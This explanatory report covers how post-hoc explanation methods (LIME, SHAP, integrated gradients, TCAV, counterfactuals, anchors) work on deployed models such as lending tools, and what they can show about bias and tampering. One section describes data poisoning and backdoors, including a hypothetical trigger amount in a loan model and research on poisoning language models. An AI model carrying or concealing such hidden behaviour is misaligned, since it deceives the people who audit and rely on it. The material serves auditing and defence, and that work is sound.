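# What explanation methods can establish about AI models in use: bias, poisoning, manipulation and individual decisions

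## What does it mean to explain a model that is already in use?

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build one for lending, a bank collects records of past loans, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its predictions fit what the borrowers did. The finished model takes a new applicant's details and returns a risk score, and the bank decides whether to lend based on that score. Explaining the model means describing, in terms a person can follow, how its outputs come from its inputs.

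Developers use explanations to find mistakes in a model before releasing it. Once the model is in use, other people want explanations for other reasons. A regulator may suspect discrimination, a security team may suspect tampering, and a refused applicant wants to know why. In this report, the operator is the organisation that runs the model and makes decisions with it. An examiner is anyone who inspects the model, whether its developer, the operator's staff, an auditor, a regulator or an academic researcher.

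### Questions that testing leaves open

Developers usually test a model on examples held back from training. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, concludes that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real conditions. One difficulty is drift, in which the inputs a model receives come to differ from those it was trained on. A lending model trained when interest rates were low may later score applicants who face much higher repayments, and its accuracy can fall without any error message. To notice the fall, the operator has to know the true outcomes, which Rao and colleagues describe as often late, costly or missing. It can take years to learn whether a loan will be repaid, and the operator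 never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

A model in use also provides evidence that wasn't available during testing, because its decisions leave records, though these are often scattered over several computer systems. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, relies on these records. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the auditor must use historical data on the tool's use, and may use made-up test cases only when there is too little historical data for statistical analysis.

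Laws in the United States and the European Union oblige some operators to give reasons to people harmed by a model's decisions, but the operators may not want those reasons to be revealing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, whereas a bank that has turned down a customer who may contest the decision has an interest in giving an explanation that the customer cannot use against it.

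### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can read them. The usual one in credit scoring is logistic regression. If p is the probability that a borrower defaults and x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Training sets each β to a fixed number. If the β for missed payments is 0.7, each additional missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.7, or about two, whatever the other inputs are. A generalised additive model replaces each product βx with a curve, so the effect of income, for example, can flatten out at high incomes. The reader can inspect every curve as a graph. The explainable boosting machine is a modern model of this kind that builds its curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for pairs of inputs.

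A black box is a model that people cannot read, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. An examiner of such a model has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which is a description of the model's behaviour produced by a separate procedure after training. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, give each input a number for its contribution to the output, while a counterfactual explanation describes changes to an application that would have made it succeed. An operator can use any of these methods without simplifying or disclosing the model.

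The formula of a readable model is the computation itself, whereas a post-hoc explanation can be more or less faithful to what the model computes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation can never be completely faithful, because one that reproduced the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the recipient cannot tell which. This argument is strong against explanations that imitate the model, but weaker against narrower statements. For example, "This applicant would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more income" does not reproduce the model, and anyone who can resubmit the application with that income can check it.

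That statement is also a local explanation, meaning that it concerns a single decision. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by ranking the inputs that matter most across all applicants. Bordt and colleagues point out that there is no general way to summarise everything a black box does, which is why most post-hoc methods are local. A few local explanations are weak evidence of how the model behaves overall, because income can be decisive for one applicant and irrelevant for the next.

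Lenders could avoid the problem if readable models predicted as well as black boxes. Rudin holds that they often do on tables of meaningful features, and later measurements mostly support this. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and the best black box 0.8440. The explainable model was within a preset margin of 0.005 of every competing model. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) used loans from the Lending Club platform to measure how often a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, where guessing gives 0.5. The explainable boosting machine reached 0.674, the black box XGBoost 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. They did not tune these models extensively, so the order means little,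 but the gaps are small. Ten of the 87 inputs were enough to keep nearly all of the performance.

Readable methods have limits. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 of them on 216 datasets. They found no stable ranking on the 79 datasets where the task was to sort cases into two classes, as in a loan decision. A lender therefore cannot know beforehand which readable method will suit its data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that additive models lose accuracy where the result depends on many inputs acting together. This is the case for images and text, where black boxes dominate.

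A readable model may also contain relationships that don't make sense. When Schwartz and colleagues let their readable model combine pairs of inputs, its term for loan size and income implied that people with high salaries and small loans default more than people with low salaries and large loans. Because the model was readable, they could at least see this odd pattern and remove it.

### Five claims that need different evidence

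A finding about a model in use may amount to any of five claims. For a refused loan they are:

- The decision depended on particular inputs, such as the applicant's income.
- The decision was right, or it was wrong.
- The model treats groups of people differently.
- Someone corrupted the model's training.
- Someone has changed the system since its last inspection.

Explanation methods bear most directly on which inputs mattered. The other claims often can't be inferred from the same result.

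An explanation can be faithful to a model even when the model's output is wrong. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, requires more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin calculates that if the people filling in the forms mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. If a clerk enters five past arrests instead of one, a perfectly faithful explanation would attribute the high score to the five arrests, but the score would still be wrong.

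COMPAS also shows how a claim about which inputs a model uses can be confused with a claim about how its scores differ between groups. ProPublica, a US news organisation, built a simple linear model of COMPAS scores. Race was a factor in that model even after controlling for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears not to be linear, and that race correlates with both age and criminal history. The effects of age and criminal history can therefore appear as effects of race in a linear model. If Rudin is right, the claim that COMPAS uses race lacks support. Any difference in scores between black and white defendants would remain, and comparing the scores directly is enough to establish it.

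Corrupted training may leave no trace in a model's ordinary decisions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, describes hidden behaviours that stay dormant throughout normal testing. If a model with such behaviours made an ordinary refusal, a faithful explanation of it would look unremarkable. The programme also found that models develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. An examiner who finds a pattern that reliably fools a model has therefore found a fault, but needs further evidence to call it sabotage.

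To show that a system has changed, an examiner has to compare it with an earlier state. A model may have been unfair from the start without any tampering, and a change may only be a routine update.

### Bias

People use the word "bias" for three things. The first is direct use, where a protected trait, such as ethnicity or sex, is itself an input and affects the output. The second is proxy use, where another input stands in for the trait, as a postcode can for ethnicity. The third is unequal results, which are differences between groups in approvals or errors, whatever inputs the model uses.

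If a lender deletes the ethnicity column from its data, its model can no longer use ethnicity directly. Postcode may contain much of the same information, so the model can still use ethnicity by proxy. Approval rates can also differ between groups without direct or proxy use, if one group has lower incomes and income predicts repayment. No calculation on the model can settle whether such a difference is unlawful.

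Examiners can detect unequal results with an outcome test, which compares decisions or errors between groups without explaining the model. Local Law 144 requires one. The auditor computes the rate at which the tool selects candidates from each group and divides it by the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 30% of one group and 50% of the most-selected group, the first group's impact ratio is 0.6. A model that passes such a test can still have the other two kinds of bias. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests of non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

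### Poisoning, backdoors and manipulation

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard vocabulary for attacks on models. NIST counts poisoning and evasion among the most widely studied attacks.

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The attacker may want to worsen the model's predictions or to install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a lending model with a backdoor might approve every applicant who asks for exactly 7,313 euros and score everyone else normally. An attacker with access to the model's weights can also install a backdoor by editing them directly.

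Large training sets protect models against poisoning less than one might expect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents an attack needed stayed nearly constant, even though the largest training set was more than forty times the size of the smallest.

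Manipulation has three senses, which differ in who does what to whom:

- Doctored inputs. An outsider leaves the model alone and crafts an input that makes it fail. NIST's term for this is evasion.
- A model altered after release. Someone replaces or edits the model that examiners had approved, so the earlier approval no longer applies to what is running.
- An operator who misleads the examiner. The model may be exactly what its developers intended, and the deception lies in what the operator shows of it.

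An operator can mislead an examiner without lying, by picking the explanation method that gives the most convenient result. Bordt and colleagues applied four established methods to one prediction by one model and got conflicting results about which inputs mattered. An outsider will have trouble showing that the operator's choice of method was improper.

### What the examiner is allowed to see

How far an examiner can get with any of these questions depends on access.

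| Access | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Sending chosen inputs and seeing the outputs, and nothing more | The operator; users of a public service; auditors by agreement |
| Decision records with outcomes | Comparing past decisions with each other and with what happened later | The operator; auditors and regulators who obtain them from it |
| Weight access | Reading the model's parameters and internal activity | The developer; an operator that hosts the model itself; anyone, if the developer has published the weights |
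| Training data | Searching for planted, mislabelled or unrepresentative examples | The developer, and often nobody else |

A party may have the access described in one row without having the access described in another. For example, a regulator may hold years of decision records but have no way to query the model. An operator that bought its model from a supplier may run it every day but, as Reese and colleagues note, have little or no view of the data behind it.

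Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. Cen and Alur set query access as the minimum because it provides evidence about the system in use without exposing trade secrets. Training data is weaker evidence about that system, since the same data can produce many different models. Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough, because a limited number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, and ordinary test sets miss backdoors in particular.

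Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim being tested is specified. To learn whether a decision depended on income, an examiner can change the income and observe the output. To check for unequal results between groups, the examiner needs records that include group membership, and to check whether past decisions were correct, the examiner needs data on outcomes. For suspected poisoning, Casper and colleagues recommend access to the training data. To detect a change since the last inspection, the examiner needs a trustworthy record of the earlier version, and none of the four kinds of access provides one unless someone kept it.

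In practice, outsiders get little access to AI models in use. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that outside audits of the leading AI systems had relied mainly on queries and limited documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still argued for deeper access, including to incident reports, internal risk assessments and decision logs. Journalists and other examiners whom the operator has not hired sometimes work without its knowledge, and can use only what any member of the public can obtain. A refused applicant typically has only their own application, the decision and whatever explanation the operator sends.

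## How do the main methods produce an explanation?

Most post-hoc methods explain a decision by changing the applicant's details and recording how the model's output responds. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes several of them as ways of analysing a model's sensitivity to its input. Influence functions instead trace an output back to particular training examples. Methods that change the input differ in which changes they make and how they summarise the responses, and a model small enough to work by hand shows how much these differences matter.

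Suppose a lender's model has two inputs. D is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The model computes

default risk = 0.10 + 0.10D + 0.10M + 0.30DM

and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.35. Someone with neither problem has a risk of 0.10, and someone with only one of them has a risk of 0.20. The applicant has both, so the risk is 0.60 and the lender refuses. The last term is an interaction, which adds 0.30 only when both problems are present. Much of the difficulty in explaining this refusal lies in deciding how to divide that 0.30 between the two inputs.

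### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe the case by features a person can understand, such as the presence of a word in a text.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by changing some of these features at random.
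3. Submit each copy to the model and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original case.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The linear model g is the one that makes this sum over all the altered copies z as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the black box's output for a copy, g(z) is the linear model's output for it, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The weight is exp(−distance²/σ²), so it shrinks as copies become less like the original. The user sets σ, which determines the size of the neighbourhood.

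The small lender has only four kinds of applicant, so LIME can test them all. If a copy with one feature changed counts half as much as the applicant, and a copy with both changed counts a quarter as much, the best-fitting linear model has a coefficient of 0.30 for high debt and 0.30 for the missed payment. If all four copies count equally, both coefficients fall to 0.25, and if the altered copies count for very little, both approach 0.40. The coefficients change with the size of the neighbourhood, even though the lender's model stays the same.

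The linear model with coefficients of 0.30 also estimates the applicant's risk as 0.57 instead of 0.60, because adding up separate effects cannot reproduce an interaction. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user.

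LIME needs only query access. It fits a simple approximation of the model around the case being explained and identifies which features raise or lower the approximation's output. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that LIME sorts numerical inputs into quartiles before fitting. A coefficient for income therefore describes the effect of being in the applicant's income quartile, not of earning one more euro.

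### SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a comparison group, which is a set of other cases. The SHAP value of input i is

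φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The terms have the following meanings:

- n is the number of inputs, and S is a set of inputs that does not include i. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the other inputs take values from the comparison group.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in that average when input i also takes the applicant's value.
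- The fraction containing factorials is a weight. If one reveals the applicant's inputs in a random order, it is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose that half of the lender's comparison group have high debt, half have missed a payment, and the two are independent. The group's average risk is 0.275. Revealing the applicant's high debt raises the average by 0.125 to 0.40, and then revealing the missed payment raises it by 0.20 to 0.60. In the opposite order, the missed payment adds 0.125 and the debt adds 0.20. The SHAP value of debt is the average of its two effects, (0.125 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.1625, and the missed payment has the same value.

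The two values add up to 0.325, the gap between 0.275 and 0.60. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values combine it with two other properties. An absent input gets no credit, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof assumes that v is fixed, so the user still has to decide which cases to compare with and how to fill in the inputs that have not yet been revealed.

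Calculating Shapley values exactly for n inputs requires considering 2ⁿ sets of inputs, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Kernel SHAP instead samples these sets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. It needs query access to the model and data for the comparison group. The result divides the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for the group among the inputs.

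A SHAP value is easy to mistake for the effect of changing an input. In a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of income is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the average income. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a value of zero, even if earning more would sharply reduce the predicted risk. SHAP values also describe the model, not the world outside it. Ragodos and colleagues found that 42% of 150 business research papers using SHAP or LIME drew conclusions about the underlying data from explanations of a model.

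### The choice of comparison group

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that a SHAP value computed in this way is an average. One can compare the applicant with each member of the group separately and then take the mean of the results. For the small lender this gives:

| Compared with people who have | Their risk | Value of high debt | Value of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
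| Neither problem | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A missed payment but low debt | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| High debt but no missed payment | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Both problems | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the above, in equal numbers | 0.275 | 0.1625 | 0.1625 |

Compared with people who missed a payment but have low debt, the applicant differs only in having high debt. Debt therefore accounts for the whole gap of 0.40 and the missed payment for none of it. The model and the applicant's details are the same in every row. In practice, SHAP software often uses a sample of rows from a dataset as the comparison group. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs with different samples can therefore give different explanations of the same decision.

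When inputs are correlated, the result also depends on how the unrevealed inputs are filled in. The calculation above, known as the interventional version, fills them in without regard to the inputs already revealed. The conditional version fills them in from people who match the applicant on the revealed inputs. Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a model that recommends every man and no woman for a job with a moving company, regardless of lifting ability. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the interventional version gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. The conditional version gives 0.05 to each, because learning that an applicant lifts well also reveals that he is a man.

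*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes this choice as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". An examiner who wants to know which inputs the hiring model uses should prefer the interventional version, since the conditional one gives half the credit to an input the model ignores. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that the conditional version is highly sensitive to sparse data, which is a problem when few people match the applicant on several inputs at once. However, the interventional version may test the model on combinations of inputs that never occur (no woman in Merrick and Taly's data lifts well, for example), and training gives little reason to trust the model's output for these.

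### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to each input, meaning how fast the output would change if that input changed very slightly and the others stayed the same. If the lender's D could take any value between 0 and 1, the slope for debt would be 0.10 + 0.30M, which is 0.40 for an applicant who has missed a payment. An examiner usually needs access to the weights to compute gradients exactly, but can estimate them with query access by making small changes to the inputs. Gradients are of little use for models built from decision trees, because the output of these models changes in steps and is flat in between.

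Flat regions also cause problems for gradients in neural networks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. The same could happen in a credit model if extra income stopped raising the score above a certain level. The gradient for income would then be zero for a rich applicant, even though their income had raised their score.

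Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, called integrated gradients, begins with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope for input i along the line from the baseline (α = 0) to the actual input (α = 1). Multiplying it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives that input's share of the change in output. In the lender example, the baseline has neither problem. The slope for debt at point α is 0.10 + 0.30α, which averages 0.25, so debt gets 0.25. The missed payment also gets 0.25. Together they account for the 0.50 difference between the baseline's risk and the applicant's.

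SHAP gives the same numbers for this baseline, but it doesn't always agree with integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with value 1, because it determines the output all along the line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

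Integrated gradients usually take 20 to 300 evaluations of the model, but they need access to its gradients. The result is always relative to a baseline input. A black image is a common baseline for image models, but lending has no obvious neutral applicant to use as one.

### Concept tests

A score for each pixel or word may mean little to a person. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how much a concept chosen by the examiner, such as stripes in pictures of zebras, influences the model. The examiner defines the concept by collecting examples of it, and 30 images were enough in some experiments in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017).

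The examiner runs the examples and a set of random inputs through the network and records the activity in one of its layers. A linear classifier is then trained to separate the two sets. The concept vector is the direction from the random inputs towards the examples. The examiner then takes an input, such as a picture of a zebra, and calculates whether a small step along this vector would raise or lower the model's score for "zebra". This calculation also uses a gradient, but inside the network and in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which the step raises the score.

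Even a random set of examples yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random inputs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. On two widely used image networks, the method confirmed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

TCAV requires access to the model's weights and examples of the concept being tested. A lender whose model reads applicants' letters could collect letters that mention illness, and test whether moving the network's activity in the direction associated with illness tends to raise the predicted risk. The score would measure how often the predicted risk rises across refused applicants, but not by how much, and it would not explain any single refusal.

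### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that people affected by a decision can make use of an explanation without understanding the model. The counterfactual explanation they propose identifies the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. To find one, Wachter and colleagues look for an altered input x′ that minimises

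λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the actual input x and the altered one. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. Their version uses gradients, but an examiner with only query access can search by trial and error.

The result depends on how one measures distance, because a euro of income and a year of employment have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues showed this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, a plain squared distance led to an impossible grade average of −1.6. They then divided each change by the typical variation in that input and added up the results.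 This measure left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4. It also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps explanations short.

The network's counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that its predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, even though the same network had scored them. An input that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may therefore still have affected the decision.

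The small lender's refusal has two equally short counterfactuals. The applicant's risk would have been 0.20 with either low debt or no missed payment, so either change alone would have reversed the refusal. Resubmitting the altered application confirms either one, but it is much harder to confirm that no smaller change would have worked. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) notes that practical searches use shortcuts and don't guarantee the nearest counterfactual.

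### Anchors

An anchor describes what was enough to produce a decision, rather than what would have changed it, as a counterfactual does. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a rule that holds for the case and nearly always leads to the same decision, whatever the other inputs are. A rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it that receive the same decision as the original, and its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. The method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%.

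The basic search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it tests the candidate conditions on sampled cases and keeps the one that appears most precise. Anchors need query access to the model and a source of realistic cases to sample. In a model of Lending Club loans, one anchor for predicting a bad loan was a FICO score (a common US credit score) of 649 or less. For scores between 649 and 699, the rule also included the loan amount.

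In the small lender's comparison group, the rule "high debt" has a precision of 50%, since half the people with high debt have not missed a payment and would get the loan. "High debt and a missed payment" has a precision of 100% and covers a quarter of the group, so it is the anchor. If 96% of the group had missed a payment, "high debt" alone would pass the threshold. Like a SHAP value, an anchor depends on the cases used for comparison.

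### One refusal, three correct answers

The applicant could now receive three different accounts of the same refusal, all faithful to the model. In the first, debt and the missed payment contributed equally, at 0.1625 each. In the second, debt contributed 0.40 and the missed payment contributed nothing. In the third, each was decisive, because removing either would have reversed the decision.

The equal contributions explain why the applicant's risk is higher than the average for the whole comparison group. The values of 0.40 and 0 explain why it is higher than the risk of people who missed a payment but have low debt. The missed payment gets 0 here because everyone being compared has missed one. The statement that each problem was decisive compares the applicant with altered versions of the same application, and it depends on the lender's limit of 0.35 as well as the risk.

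Confusing these questions can lead to bad advice. An applicant who read the debt's SHAP value of 0.1625 as the benefit of paying it off would expect a risk of 0.4375, which is still too high for a loan. Paying it off would lower the risk to 0.20, because removing either the debt or the missed payment eliminates the full extra 0.30 from their interaction. Each removal lowers the risk by 0.40, and the two effects add up to 0.80, more than the applicant's entire risk. SHAP divides the interaction between the inputs so that their values add up correctly, which means those values cannot also equal the full effect of removing each input.

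Real models have many more inputs and interactions, and methods often disagree about the same case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of these disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the comparison group, the path from a baseline and the size of the neighbourhood. It concludes that every feature attribution method relies on assumptions, and recommends that anyone who publishes an attribution also report these choices. A lender following this advice would tell the refused applicant which group it had compared them with.

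## When does an explanation tell us something true about the model?

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. The three accounts of the small lender's refusal were all faithful, which anyone could confirm by working through a formula with four terms. When a model has thousands of parameters, nobody knows the true reasons for its decision, so the explanation can't be checked against them. Researchers first used indirect tests instead. More recent work has produced theorems about how much an explanation can reveal even when the software calculates it perfectly.

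### Measuring faithfulness without an answer key

Most tests change the inputs that an explanation names and record how the model's output responds. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the named inputs are removed, and a large fall is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only the named inputs remain, and a small fall is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A third measure, infidelity, checks whether an attribution predicts how the output changes when the inputs change, and it can contradict either of the other two.

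Suppose another lender starts every applicant at a risk of 0.10. It adds 0.40 for high debt, a missed payment or both, and 0.10 for a recent change of job. An applicant with all three has a risk of 0.60. One explanation of the refusal names the debt, and another names the job change:

| Input named | Risk without that input | Risk with only that input |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Recent change of job | 0.50 | 0.20 |

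Removing the debt changes nothing, because the missed payment keeps the 0.40 in place. Comprehensiveness therefore ranks the job change higher, while sufficiency ranks the debt higher because it produces most of the risk by itself. Both measurements are correct because they test different things. Comprehensiveness tests whether the decision depended on the input, and sufficiency tests whether the input was enough by itself. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the explanation claims, and that this claim depends on how the explanation is used.

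Some measures also favour particular methods. Sarpong and Commey describe one that checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output. SHAP passes it automatically, because its values always add up that way.

### Sanity checks

A less demanding test checks only whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied it to saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and recomputed the map after each step. They also shuffled the training labels and trained a new network to memorise them. If a map looks the same for the original network as for one with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels, it can't be describing what the original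 network learned.

Plain gradients changed as they should, as did GradCAM, which computes its map from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, barely changed however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but a person looking at the map could still make out the bird in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues warned against judging explanations by eye.

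The checks became a standard way to accept or reject methods, but later work found faults in them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested guided backpropagation on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and the method passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure noise does extremely well, since two noise maps never look alike. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones working. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When they blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than plain or integrated gradients. Passing the randomisation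 check is therefore weak evidence that a method is faithful, and a faithful method may fail it.

### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Different explanation methods may not confirm each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down, but they did not expect the numbers to match.

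Krishna and colleagues then measured these kinds of agreement for six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset, which has more inputs. On news text, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. By contrast, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 on images divided into patches.

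Disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them is wrong, since the small lender's debt could correctly receive either 0.1625 or 0.40, depending on the question being asked. Practitioners rarely settle which question that is. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, people described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to resolve the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, but methods that agree can still share an error.

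SHAP can also give different explanations of the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* kept the model and the applicant fixed and repeated the calculation with different random comparison groups of 100 people, the size used in the software's own tutorials. For a neural network trained on the public dataset Give Me Some Credit, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. The problem was less serious on the German credit data, where the usual top input stayed first in about 96% of runs. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable. The SHAP values changed only slightly between runs, but a slight change is enough to reorder inputs with similar values.

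Condensing the comparison group into a few typical people made the results much more repeatable, but the top three inputs often differed from those obtained with the full training data. A lender could therefore send every applicant a stable list of reasons that the full calculation would not produce. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends running the calculation several times and reporting how much the results vary.

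Explanations can also change when a model is retrained. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained models from different random starting points and compared their five most important inputs. It measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of inputs on both by the number on either. The average was about 0.8 for two kinds of tree ensemble and 0.38 for a neural network. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the order of importance was unstable for 23% of pairs of inputs across 50 models trained on the same data. These differences need not be errors, because a retrained model may use its inputs differently. But they limit how far an explanation of a model applies after retraining.

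### When an explanation is informative

With unlimited computing power, the software would not need to sample, and repeated SHAP runs on the same model would agree. Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation would reveal even then, and assume that the software calculates every explanation exactly. They compare two collections of models:

- The first contains every model that the recipient considers possible and that gives this applicant the observed output.
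- The second contains only those models from the first collection for which the explanation would also be correct.

The recipient then considers a random sample of other applicants. An explanation is informative if the models in the second collection can produce fewer combinations of outputs on such a sample than those in the first. If every combination is still possible, the recipient has learned nothing about how the model treats anyone else. In symbols, with S for the sample, an explanation is informative when

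P( F_explain restricted to S ⊊ F_predict restricted to S ) > 0

where F_predict is the first collection and F_explain is the second.

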